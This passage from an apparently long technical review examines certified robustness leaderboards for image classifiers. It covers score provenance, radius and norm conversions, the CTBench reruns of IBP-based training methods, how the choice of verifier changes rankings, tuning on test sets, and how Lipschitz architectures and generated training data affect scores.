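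A method's score can depend on who trains the network. In the CIFAR-10 table for ℓ2 radius 36/255, the leaderboard gives 58.4% for GloRo, a training method that keeps a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant small, and a comment adds that a later paper reproduced it at 60.0%. The higher score would move GloRo past the entry directly above it, which has 59.16%. The leaderboard lists the later paper under its preprint title, *Scaling in Depth*, but it was published at NeurIPS as *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*. All three GloRo authors also worked on that paper, so the reproduction was not independent. The leaderboard's older edition lists GloRo at 51.0%.

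IBP has a similar history. The leaderboard lists Gowal and colleagues' score at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 as 32.04%. AI-secure gives the same number with a note that others could reproduce only about 28% to 29%, but the current edition has dropped this note. Mao and colleagues later trained IBP networks and reached 35.28%. A leaderboard score comes from one group's training run, and another group using the same method can score several points higher or lower.

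A paper's scores at different radii may come from different networks, even when every number is correct. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, reprint several results for DRT, a way of training ensembles of smoothed classifiers. One DRT model certifies 70.4% of CIFAR-10 images at ℓ2 radius 0.25 but only 34.4% at 1.0. Another certifies 67.0% and 39.5% at the same radii. The leaderboard lists 70.4% in one table and 39.5% in the other, a combination that neither model achieves. This is fine for a record of the best score at each radius, but misleading for someone who needs one classifier to do well at both.

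It may also explain a discrepancy in the same paper. At radius 1.0, Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 40.5% for their own method and 34.8% for Salman and colleagues, a lead of almost six points. They say the competing scores come from the SoK, but the leaderboard has Salman and colleagues at 40%. Both numbers can be right if the 34.8% belongs to a network that did well at a smaller radius, but the lead over the best published score is then only half a point.

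### Scores measured at another radius

The MNIST table for ℓ2 radius 1.58 has eight entries, and the comments show that half of them should be read with some care. The table below lists the top six and what each score establishes about that radius.

| Rank | Method | Listed score | Certified accuracy at 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearest prototype classifier | 73.0% | 73.0%, but not a neural network |
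| 2 | SmoothMix (smoothing) | 70.7% | At least 70.7% |
| 3 | Consistency regularisation (smoothing) | 70.5% | At least 70.5% |
| 4 | Curvature bounds | 69.79% | At most 69.79% |
| 5 | Smoothing with additive noise | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 6 | GloRo | 62.8% | 62.8% |

SmoothMix and consistency regularisation are marked "at least" because their papers give results at radius 1.75. Every change of size 1.58 or less is also a change of size 1.75 or less, so a certificate at the larger radius covers the smaller one. An image with no certificate at 1.75 may still have one at 1.58, so the score at 1.58 can be higher but not lower.

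A score at a smaller radius gives only an upper limit on the score at a larger one, because a certificate at 1.5 doesn't cover perturbations between 1.5 and 1.58. AI-secure lists consistency regularisation at 82.2% for radius 1.5. If that number and the 70.5% at a larger radius are each the method's best at their radius, its best score at 1.58 lies between them. A straight line between the two points gives about 78.5%, so on these numbers the method in third place is probably better than the one in first.

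The same reasoning changes which method leads the CIFAR-10 table for ℓ2 radius 36/255 (about 0.14). The first entry there has 78.1%, but in the table for radius 0.25, Salman and colleagues have 81% and a method that removes noise with a diffusion model has 79.3%. Both must score at least as high at 0.14. The maintainers explain in a note under the table that they leave such entries out to avoid duplication, but a reader who copies only the ranks will name the wrong leader. LipNeXt's 81.7% is the highest of these scores measured at 36/255, but it is less than a point above what Salman and colleagues' 2019 result already guarantees.

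Entries measured at a smaller radius are more of a problem, because they make a method look better than it is. The older edition ranks a method second at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 with a score of 37.4%, but that score comes from a radius of about 7.65/255. The difference is small, but 37.4% is still only an upper limit on the method's score at 8/255.

The same stated radius can differ much more when it is measured in different units. Many programs normalise images before passing them to the network, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the program applies a radius of 8/255 to the normalised values, the attacker can change the original pixel values by only 2/255. AI-secure suspects an error of this kind in its top entry at 8/255, a result of 39.88%, and warns that it may not be reproducible. The current edition no longer includes that paper.

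### Turning an ℓ2 certificate into an ℓ∞ certificate

The highest score on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255 is 68.2%, from Salman and colleagues' smoothed classifiers. Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius, so this score is converted from an ℓ2 result. AI-secure states this in a comment, but the current table omits it.

The translation follows from the definitions of the two norms. Let an image have d values, and let δ be a change that the ℓ∞ attacker is allowed to make, so that no value changes by more than ε. Then

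‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) ≤ √(d·ε²) = ε√d.

For an input with d values, every change within ℓ∞ radius ε also lies within ℓ2 radius ε√d, so a certificate for ℓ2 radius R is also a certificate for ℓ∞ radius R/√d. This argument can't give a larger ℓ∞ radius, because an attacker who changes every value by ε reaches an ℓ2 distance of exactly ε√d.

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 is about 0.00784, so a smoothed classifier needs a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 0.00784 × 55.4 = 0.435 to be certified at that ℓ∞ radius.

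This lets readers check the leaderboard for consistency. According to the older edition, Salman and colleagues certify 82% of images at ℓ2 radius 0.25 and 65% at 0.5. Their score at 0.435 must lie between those two figures, and it does, at 68.2%. On ImageNet, where certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52, their score of 38.2% lies between their 45% at ℓ2 radius 1.0 and 28% at 2.0.

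The check also turns up missing entries. MACER certifies 59% of CIFAR-10 images at ℓ2 radius 0.5, so it must certify at least 59% at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. That would be enough for seventh place in the table, but MACER isn't in it, presumably because nobody did the conversion.

The translation is valid, but it requires the smoothed classifier to withstand changes that the ℓ∞ threat model rules out. Within an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, an attacker who changes only one colour value could move it by 110 of its 255 steps, whereas the ℓ∞ attacker may move it by only two. This excess grows with √d, which is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. On MNIST, the ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 would require an ℓ2 radius of 8.4, and the best smoothing entries reach only about 70% certified accuracy at 1.75. This is probably why the ℓ∞ tables for MNIST contain no smoothing entries.

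A better conversion is unlikely to help much. Li and colleagues cite work showing that Gaussian noise followed by this conversion gives the largest ℓ∞ radius of the smoothing methods compared. They also cite proofs that any method using only the class probabilities under noise will perform poorly in the ℓ∞ norm on high-dimensional images.

Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to an ℓ2 certificate involves no √d factor. If the total ℓ2 change is at most ε, no single value can change by more than ε, so a certificate for ℓ∞ radius ε also holds for ℓ2 radius ε. But the usual ℓ∞ radii give very small ℓ2 radii. For example, 8/255 is about 0.03, well below the smallest ℓ2 radius on the leaderboard.

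Two of the standard ℓ2 radii are too small to cover the ℓ∞ radii they are paired with. AI-secure describes the ℓ2 radius of 1.58 on MNIST as "transformed" from an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, and 36/255 on CIFAR-10 as transformed from 2/255. Under the rule above, the ℓ2 radii would have to be 2.8 and 0.435. A certificate at 1.58 covers an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.056, and one at 36/255 covers about 0.65/255. A score in one of these ℓ2 tables therefore can't be read as a score at the paired ℓ∞ radius.

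### Entries that make different claims

The MNIST table marks the curvature method's result "at most" because, according to the leaderboard's comment, the method's certificate rules out only the runner-up, which is the wrong class with the highest score on the unmodified image.

Checking only the runner-up is not enough, because another class may overtake the true class even when the runner-up can't. Suppose the true class scores 5.0, the runner-up 4.0 and a third class 3.5. If changes within the radius can shrink the lead over the runner-up by at most 0.8, the runner-up can't win. But if they can shrink the lead over the third class by 1.6, the third class can. Checking all nine classes could lower the score of 69.79% but not raise it. The next entry has 69.0%, so losing eight images in a thousand would swap the two. The printed leaderboard gives the same score without the warning.

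The nearest prototype classifier in first place has a sound certificate, but it isn't a neural network. It assigns an image to the class of the most similar stored example. Boosted decision trees also appear on MNIST at ℓ∞ radius 0.3, in ninth place with 87.54%. These entries belong in a table for someone who wants a certified digit classifier of any kind, but not in one that measures progress in certifying neural networks.

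Mixing deterministic and probabilistic certificates in one leaderboard does little harm. With α at most 0.001, false certificates can hardly affect the ranking, and readers who would accept either kind have good reason to want them side by side. At ℓ∞ radius 2/255, the top two entries use smoothing and reach 68.2% and 63.8%, while the best deterministic entry reaches 63.78%. The last two are too close to justify separate ranks.

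The ranking does not show how much computation each classifier needs to make a prediction. A Lipschitz network needs one forward pass, while smoothed classifiers that also run a diffusion model to remove the noise need the most computation. Emmanouilidis and colleagues measured about 36 minutes per ImageNet image for DensePure, which leads the table at ℓ2 radius 1.0 with 67.0%, compared with three minutes for ordinary smoothing.

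The certificate-type column doesn't separate these families either. In the ℓ1 norm, a special noise distribution lets a smoothed classifier's certificate be computed exactly, so the entry that uses it counts as deterministic. That entry leads on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0 with 63.07%, just ahead of a probabilistic entry with 63%.

Probabilistic robustness is a much weaker claim than a probabilistic certificate, despite the similar name. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that a classifier's answer stays correct when the input changes at random. If that probability is 99.9%, one random change in a thousand causes an error, and an attacker can search for those changes. A probabilistic certificate rules them all out, apart from a small chance α that the certification procedure went wrong. Probabilistic robustness scores, however high, therefore don't belong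 in a table of certified accuracy.

The certificates of Emmanouilidis and colleagues would also be hard to place. Their formula for the radius depends on the local Lipschitz constant of a pretrained network, which they estimate using the CLEVER method. The estimate can be too low, which makes the radius too large. Without an upper bound on the constant, or at least a known error probability, the result is neither a deterministic certificate nor a probabilistic one that meets the 99.9% rule.

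### Whether to use a compiled leaderboard at all

The best argument for the format is coverage, since no group has rerun all the methods behind those 151 rows. The alternative requires a group to train every model itself, as Zhang and colleagues did for the 229 models on the *PRBench* leaderboard, using 13 training methods.

The leaderboard's other strength is its comments. Readers can find nearly all the problems in the MNIST table by reading the comments in the last column, whereas the results tables in ordinary papers often include the same numbers with no explanation.

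However, the rank column implies an order that the entries often don't justify. Papers quote the top score as the state of the art and rarely include the comments that accompany it. Some comments have disappeared from the leaderboard itself, such as the warning about IBP and the note that the 68.2% is a translation. The older edition also marked several scores that came from only 100 or 500 test images.

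The leaderboard works well as a quick index of which papers to read for a given norm and radius. It is much less useful as evidence that one method beats another, especially when their scores are a few points apart.

Compiled tables would be more reliable if they had a column naming the source of each score, as the main comparison in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* does. Most of its scores come from Mao and colleagues' rerun, but the score for CC-Dist, a rival method, comes from that method's own paper, so the column lets readers see where the comparison is weakest. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the copied CC-Dist score is 64.60%, but it fell to 59.80% when the AD-CERT team trained the method in their own setup. They think the drop is mainly due to using a different teacher network.

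### Questions to ask before ranking an entry

Most of these questions take a few minutes to answer from the original paper. An entry with no clear answer can stay in the table unranked.

1. Which norm did the authors certify, and does the radius apply to the original pixel values or to normalised ones? If the score is a translation, check that the factor is √d.
2. At what radius did they measure the score? A larger radius than the table's gives a lower limit, and a smaller one gives an upper limit.
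3. Does the certificate rule out every wrong class, and does it rest on a proven bound or on an estimate?
4. If it is probabilistic, what is α?
5. Who trained the network, and does the number come from a table, a figure or someone else's paper? Note the version, since scores change between preprint and publication.
6. How many test images does the score cover?
7. Do the paper's scores at other radii come from the same network, and what is that network's natural accuracy?
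8. Did the training use extra data?

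## Comparing training methods after equal tuning and verification

The surest way to check a copied score is to train the method again, but this takes a lot of compute in certified training. Mao and colleagues reran certified training methods for their benchmark, CTBench. They report that training and verifying one network with each of six methods on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255 took about 390 hours on a single graphics card, four fifths of it for verification. Tuning takes far more compute because every combination of settings needs its own network.

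Researchers who propose a new method usually train only that method and copy the scores of the others. If the new method scores two points above a copied number, the method itself may be better, but the gain may also come from the network, the length of training, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which researchers choose by trial and error), the verifier or the time limit. Researchers can also keep tuning their own method until it beats the copied number, while nobody retunes the old one. Mao and colleagues argue that published methods are systematically under-tuned as a result, so they tuned and trained all of them in one codebase.

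### The loss each method minimises

Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the true class scores well above the others. For robustness, the ideal target is the worst-case loss, which is the largest loss anywhere within the radius. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, so researchers approximate it. An attack such as PGD gives a value that may be too low, and a sound bound gives one that may be too high. The six methods in CTBench combine these in different ways:

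- IBP computes the loss from the lowest margins that its intervals allow.
- CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and a linear relaxation for the output. Mao and colleagues use a variant called loss fusion, which bounds the loss directly instead of each class's margin, so the cost doesn't grow with the number of classes.
- SABR first runs an attack and then applies IBP to a small box around the input that the attack found. The box lies inside the allowed region, and its radius is a fraction λ of the full one.
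- TAPS splits the network in two. It applies IBP to the first part and then runs an attack on the second part, starting from the box that IBP produced. The overestimate from IBP and the underestimate from the attack partly cancel.
- STAPS is TAPS applied to SABR's small box.
- MTL-IBP computes an attack loss and an IBP loss and minimises the weighted average (1 − τ)·L_PGD + τ·L_IBP.

IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP give different losses on the toy network 2 + z₁ − z₂, where z₁ and z₂ both equal ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the output is always 2. If the output is the margin m in a two-class problem with loss ln(1 + e^−m), the true worst-case loss is 0.13. IBP's lower bound on the margin is 0, which gives a loss of 0.69. If SABR's attack returns the point (0.9, 0.9) and the small box has radius 0.1, x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.6 and 2.0, so the lower bound on the margin is 1.6 and the loss is 0.18. MTL-IBP gives 0.41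 with τ = 0.5, the value Mao and colleagues chose for MNIST at radius 0.3, and 0.13 with τ = 0.01, their choice for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

The training losses of IBP and CROWN-IBP never fall below the true worst-case loss, while those of the other four methods can. Underestimating the worst case during training doesn't weaken the final certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network without using the training loss.

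### The common setup and two faults in earlier code

All six methods train the same network, CNN7, which has seven convolutional and linear layers and over ten million parameters. In each setting they train for the same number of epochs (passes through the training data), and the radius grows from zero to its target during a warm-up phase. The full training loss is

L = (1 − w)·L_nat + w·L_rob + L_reg,

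where L_nat is the loss on unmodified images, L_rob is one of the six losses above and L_reg contains penalties that stabilise training. To certify an image, Mao and colleagues try IBP first, then CROWN-IBP, and finally MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier that can bound several ReLUs together. The time limit is 1,000 seconds per image.

CNN7 uses batch normalisation before every ReLU, which rescales each unit's values using their mean and standard deviation over a batch of training images. Mao and colleagues found two faults in how earlier code implemented this normalisation.

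The first affects researchers who split a batch into smaller pieces to save memory, add up the gradients and update the network once. The earlier code computed the mean and standard deviation separately for each piece. Small pieces give noisy estimates, so the result was no longer equivalent to training on the full batch. CTBench passes the full batch through the network once to get these statistics, which adds little to the total computation.

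The second fault was that the statistics changed within a single training step. Earlier code typically used running averages from previous batches for the attack and the robust loss, but the current batch's statistics for the natural loss. The two losses then came from slightly different networks, so researchers couldn't properly train on a mixture of them and had to set w to 1. CTBench sets the statistics once per batch and uses them throughout. Mao and colleagues report that values of w below 1 can then greatly improve both natural and certified accuracy when the radius is small.

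It is unclear how much the faults themselves lowered the scores. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) describe several competing conventions for these statistics and say it is unclear whether any of them makes a decisive difference. The most striking evidence from Mao and colleagues is a test on a smaller network, CNN5. IBP training certified 92.88% of images in CTBench and 81.81% in an earlier codebase by De Palma and colleagues, while MTL-IBP certified 92.49% and 91.45%. Mao and colleagues used hyperparameters tuned for CNN7 in both codebases. If they did that tuning in CTBench, the comparison favours CTBench. The gap was 11 points for IBP but only one point for MTL-IBP, which suggests that the settings suited the older code badly.

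### How equal the tuning was

Networks trained with the hyperparameters from the original papers often did much better on their training images than on new ones. Mao and colleagues reduced this overfitting with L1 regularisation, which pushes weights towards zero by adding a small multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. They searched for a multiple at which performance on training images and new images roughly matched.

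The right amount depends on the radius. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a multiplier of 10⁻⁶ raised certified accuracy from 55.45% to 55.99%, but 5 × 10⁻⁶ lowered it to 54.11%. At 8/255, even 10⁻⁶ lowered certified accuracy from 35.28% to 34.36%, so none was used at that radius.

The rest of the tuning was a grid search over six main values for the L1 multiple, from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, and four for w, from 0.7 to 1.0. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the grid also included training radii of 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times the test radius. MTL-IBP had three values of τ per setting, and TAPS had six values for the strength of the gradient that passes between its two parts. Kaulen and colleagues put the total at up to 250 evaluations.

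This is much fairer than copying scores, but the methods still didn't get equal treatment. TAPS has extra hyperparameters, which give it up to six times as many possible settings as IBP. For SABR, Mao and colleagues mostly kept the original paper's value of λ and tried larger values only if many images remained uncertified despite surviving attacks. They don't describe trying smaller values. All methods shared one learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

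### Scores before and after

The table gives certified accuracy in the earlier literature and in CTBench.

| | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 97.95 → 98.26 | 93.10 → 93.80 | 52.85 → 55.99 | 34.97 → 35.28 | 17.87 → 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.76 → 98.21 | 92.98 → 93.90 | 53.97 → 57.11 | 33.38 → 32.59 | 17.93 → 22.14 |
| SABR | 98.22 → 98.40 | 93.40 → 93.68 | 62.84 → 63.61 | 35.13 → 35.34 | 20.46 → 20.96 |
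| TAPS | 98.39 → 98.52 | 93.62 → 93.95 | 61.56 → 61.27 | 35.10 → 35.25 | 20.82 → 21.58 |
| STAPS | 98.37 → 98.47 | 93.51 → 93.64 | 62.98 → 64.21 | 34.65 → 35.11 | 22.16 → 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.38 → 98.37 | 93.62 → 93.90 | 63.24 → 64.41 | 35.44 → 35.41 | 26.09 → 27.73 |
| Best method's lead over IBP | 0.44 → 0.26 | 0.52 → 0.15 | 10.39 → 8.42 | 0.47 → 0.13 | 8.22 → 7.91 |

CTBench has the higher score in 26 of the 30 cases. Of the four exceptions, MTL-IBP's drops on MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are tiny, and TAPS is 0.29 points lower on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The largest drop is CROWN-IBP's on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from 33.38% to 32.59%. Loss fusion may partly explain this drop. Kaulen and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 because CROWN-IBP generally did better without it, and they reached 34.41%.

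The best method's lead over IBP shrinks in every setting. It almost disappears at the two large radii, MNIST 0.3 and CIFAR-10 8/255, but remains about eight points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet. The newer methods therefore do improve on IBP at small radii. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's advantage in CTBench is mainly in natural accuracy, 54.28% compared with 48.51% for IBP.

Some of the gains in certified accuracy came with lower natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, natural accuracy fell from 79.76% to 77.05% for STAPS, from 80.11% to 78.82% for MTL-IBP and from 71.52% to 67.60% for CROWN-IBP. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and treated higher natural accuracy as a bonus.

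### Where IBP's improvement came from

On MNIST at radius 0.3, the best earlier published score was 93.62%, which is 52 images out of 10,000 ahead of IBP's 93.10%. In CTBench, TAPS leads with 93.95%, 15 images ahead of IBP's 93.80%. Mao and colleagues express the gap in errors. IBP had 8.15% more uncertified images than the best method in the earlier results (6.90% compared with 6.38%) and has 2.48% more in CTBench (6.20% compared with 6.05%).

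CTBench also measures the effect of its code on IBP separately from the effect of tuning. With the original hyperparameters, IBP scores 93.18% in CTBench's code, only 0.08 points above the published score. Tuning adds another 0.62 points. The total gain of 0.70 points is larger than the lead that the newer methods had claimed over IBP.

Tuning may account for nearly all of this gain, but nobody has reported results for the old code with the new settings. The other three combinations of old and new code and settings have results. If the missing combination also reached 93.80%, tuning alone would explain the gain. If it stayed near 93.10%, the new settings would help only in combination with the new code.

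Mao and colleagues give two reasons why they can't separate the causes. First, w can be tuned only with the repaired batch normalisation, so part of the search can't be run in the old code. Second, the published scores are the best of three training runs, whereas CTBench uses one fixed random seed, so rerunning the old code with its own settings would be unlikely to reproduce the published number.

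The first reason is sound in general but weak here. The best setting for IBP had w = 1, which the old code supports, so they could have tested it directly. L1 regularisation accounts for about a quarter of a point of the gain. In their L1 experiment, IBP in the new code reaches 93.56% without it and 93.82% with it (the main table has 93.80%).

Kaulen and colleagues tested the old settings in a third codebase, their own library CTRAIN. IBP scored 53.21% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 52.85% in the literature. At 8/255, CTRAIN gave lower scores than the original papers, by up to 2.3 points for MTL-IBP. They call the differences negligible, but 2.3 points is large at a radius where methods differ by less than a point. The result still supports their main conclusion that better code can't explain the higher scores they later got from tuning.

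### How the verifier changes the ranking

CTBench's most useful experiment for comparing training methods keeps six trained networks fixed and changes only the verifier. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

| Training method | IBP verifier | CROWN-IBP verifier | MN-BaB | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
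| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The ranking under MN-BaB is the exact reverse of the ranking under IBP. MTL-IBP ranks best under MN-BaB and worst under IBP, with the same weights. Training with a small τ or a small box doesn't force the intervals to be tight, which leaves the network more freedom to classify well but makes simple bounds nearly useless. Branch-and-bound can then recover most of the certificates. The newer methods' lead at this radius therefore depends on both the training method and a computationally intensive verifier. IBP training is the better choice for someone who can compute only interval bounds.

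The choice among strong verifiers matters much less. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Only one of the two could certify 15 of the images at 2/255 and nine at 8/255, though not necessarily the same one each time. Switching verifiers could therefore change these certified accuracies by at most 0.15 percentage points.

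Attack accuracies limit what any verifier can certify, so they show which differences would remain under a better one. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, no verifier could certify more than 56.10% for the IBP-trained network, so the MTL-IBP network is more robust by at least eight points. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP's true robust accuracy is between 93.80% and 94.30% and TAPS's is between 93.95% and 94.66%, so the ranges overlap. The ranges for IBP and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also overlap. In both cases, a better verifier could change the order of the networks without any retraining.

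### Tuning on the test images

Mao and colleagues follow earlier papers in certifying on what they call the validation set. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, this set has the 10,000 images usually called the test set, and they describe no separate set for tuning. Kaulen and colleagues state that CTBench, like much of the literature, tuned its hyperparameters on the test set. This inflates the scores, because the settings that score best on those images do so partly by luck.

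To test whether tuning on the test set inflates results, Kaulen and colleagues set aside 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images for tuning and then evaluated on the test set. The results were worse than with tuning on the test set in every case at 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Part of the drop may instead come from training on fewer images, unless the final networks were retrained on the full training set.

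Inflation that affects every method equally wouldn't change the ranking. But a method with more combinations to try has more chances of a lucky result, and in CTBench the methods with more combinations are mostly the newer ones. This could explain the 0.15-point lead on MNIST, but not the eight-point leads, which are much too large.

### Architecture, norm and authorship

CTBench mainly uses one architecture, CNN7, and its ranking of methods may not hold on others. On the smaller CNN5, IBP scored 92.88%, SABR 92.62% and MTL-IBP 92.49%. These scores appear to be for MNIST at radius 0.3, where MTL-IBP was ahead of both on CNN7. The methods were not retuned for CNN5, so the result is weak evidence for IBP, but it shows that a lead of a tenth of a point can depend on the network.

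The benchmark covers only deterministic certificates in the ℓ∞ norm because, according to Mao and colleagues, no scalable deterministic training method exists for other norms. That reason is reasonable for bound propagation, but Lipschitz networks such as LipNeXt provide deterministic ℓ2 certificates even on ImageNet. The ℓ∞ comparison also leaves out Lipschitz networks. One of them, SortNet, certifies 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, according to the table in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. This is five points above the best method in CTBench, with natural accuracy slightly above MTL-IBP's.

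Mao and colleagues also compare their results with one recent smoothing method, which certified at most 51.98% at 2/255, and conclude that deterministic methods dominate in the ℓ∞ norm. That conclusion fits the other evidence at 8/255, but at 2/255 the SoK's leaderboard lists a smoothed classifier with 68.2%, which is higher than any result in CTBench.

CTBench comes from researchers with a stake in the results. Mao and Vechev co-wrote the paper that introduced TAPS and STAPS, and Vechev also co-wrote those on SABR and MN-BaB, so half the methods and the main verifier came from the same group. The results show little sign of favouritism. MTL-IBP, which comes from other researchers, has the highest score in three of the five settings, and TAPS looks less impressive than before against the retuned IBP. CTBench probably underrated SABR, one of the group's own methods, more than any other.

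### What later reruns changed

Two papers from 2026 retrained networks with some of the same methods. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, averaged four runs per method and verified the networks with OVAL for up to 600 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. The last column shows a network that Kaulen and colleagues picked to compare with CTBench's.

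| | Earlier literature | Mao and colleagues | De Palma | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255, IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | – | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255, CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | – | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255, SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 79.38 / 63.54 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255, MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 63.21 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
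| Tiny ImageNet, IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | – | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | – | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 41.13 / 26.46 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 41.20 / 26.37 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP is almost seven points ahead of SABR in CTBench, but the two are level in De Palma's rerun. The verifier can't explain the gap, because CTBench's SABR network is only 21.16% accurate under attack, and certified accuracy can't exceed that. Its certified accuracy is just 0.20 points lower, so nearly every image that withstood the attacks was also certified. This usually means that training was too strict and λ should be smaller, but CTBench's tuning rule only allowed a larger λ. So CTBench probably under-tuned SABR, even though its purpose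 was to correct under-tuned baselines.

Every method can trade natural accuracy for certified accuracy, so Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing one network per method is misleading. They search for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network from that method matches or beats on both measures. They run 300 trials per method in each setting, and an optimiser uses earlier results to choose the next hyperparameters. The search includes training choices that CTBench left fixed, such as the learning rate and a gradual shift from the natural loss to the robust one.

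This shift mattered for the two oldest methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of natural accuracy and four of certified accuracy over its CTBench result. At 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP gave the best certified accuracy among networks with high natural accuracy, and the differences between all four methods were modest. This weakens the one clear advantage MTL-IBP had at that radius in CTBench. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP reached 94.00% certified accuracy, higher than any of the six methods in CTBench, with only 300 seconds of verification per image.

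They also tuned on the test set for the main comparison, and their verifier differs from CTBench's, so a small gain over CTBench could come from either tuning or verification. Complete verification was too slow to use in the search, so the optimiser used scores from IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. The experiment with six fixed networks shows that such verifiers can rank training methods badly. They are better at ranking networks trained with the same method, but for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the rank correlation with complete verification was only 0.33 across ten networks. The search may therefore have missed MTL-IBP's best networks.

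Other papers also copy scores from CTBench, and the AD-CERT paper takes most of its baselines from there. That paper uses CTBench's code but verifies its own networks with α,β-CROWN instead of MN-BaB. In all five settings, AD-CERT's lead over the best method in CTBench is smaller than the share of images that MN-BaB left undecided for that method. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, for example, the lead is 0.67 points and the undecided share is 3.28%. MN-BaB and OVAL agree closely, which suggests that the change of verifier explains little of AD-CERT's lead, but settling the question would require running α,β-CROWN on the CTBench networks.

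The copied baselines are also out of date. The AD-CERT paper, from June 2026, lists SABR at 20.96% on Tiny ImageNet, four months after De Palma reported 26.46%. The paper also retrains CC-Dist with the hyperparameters chosen for AD-CERT. Two of the most important ones match CC-Dist's original values, but using identical settings is not equal tuning and usually favours the method they were chosen for.

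Retuning every baseline may take less time than the 1,000-second limit suggests. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A 100-second limit cut this to 208 hours, and the Pareto front contained mostly the same networks, with slightly lower certified accuracy. They recommend short limits for finding the best networks and long ones only for the final scores. If time is still short, they would reduce verification time further before reducing the number of tuning trials, because running fewer trials worsened the results more.

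## Separating better methods from more data, larger models and more compute

Mao and colleagues gave every method the same architecture and training images in their ℓ∞ comparison, but papers on Lipschitz networks in the ℓ2 norm have often changed both along with the method. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, the highest deterministic score rose from about 58% in 2019 to 78.1% in 2023. Researchers designed better layers in those years, but they also enlarged the networks from two million parameters to about 80 million and began to train on extra images generated by diffusion models. The network that scores 78.1% gets only 69.2% when trained on real images alone, so almost half of the 20-point rise depends on generated images.

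### Layer design and model size

Orthogonal weight matrices give a layer Lipschitz constant 1 without shrinking distances, which helps keep the gaps between class scores large. BCOP builds each convolution from several orthogonal matrices, while SOC applies the exponential function to a skew-symmetric convolution. CPL and SLL layers subtract a bounded correction from their input, so they can easily pass the input on almost unchanged. GloRo leaves the weights unconstrained and includes the layers' Lipschitz constants in the training loss.

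The first eight rows of the table come from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*. The last two come from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023), which added eight fully connected "CHORD" layers to the large LiResNet. The model size in those two rows is an estimate that adds about 34 million parameters, for eight layers with 2,048 × 2,048 weights each, to LiResNet's 49 million.

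| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | 2M | No | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| GloRo | 2M | No | 77.0% | 60.0% |
| SOC | 27M | No | 76.4% | 63.0% |
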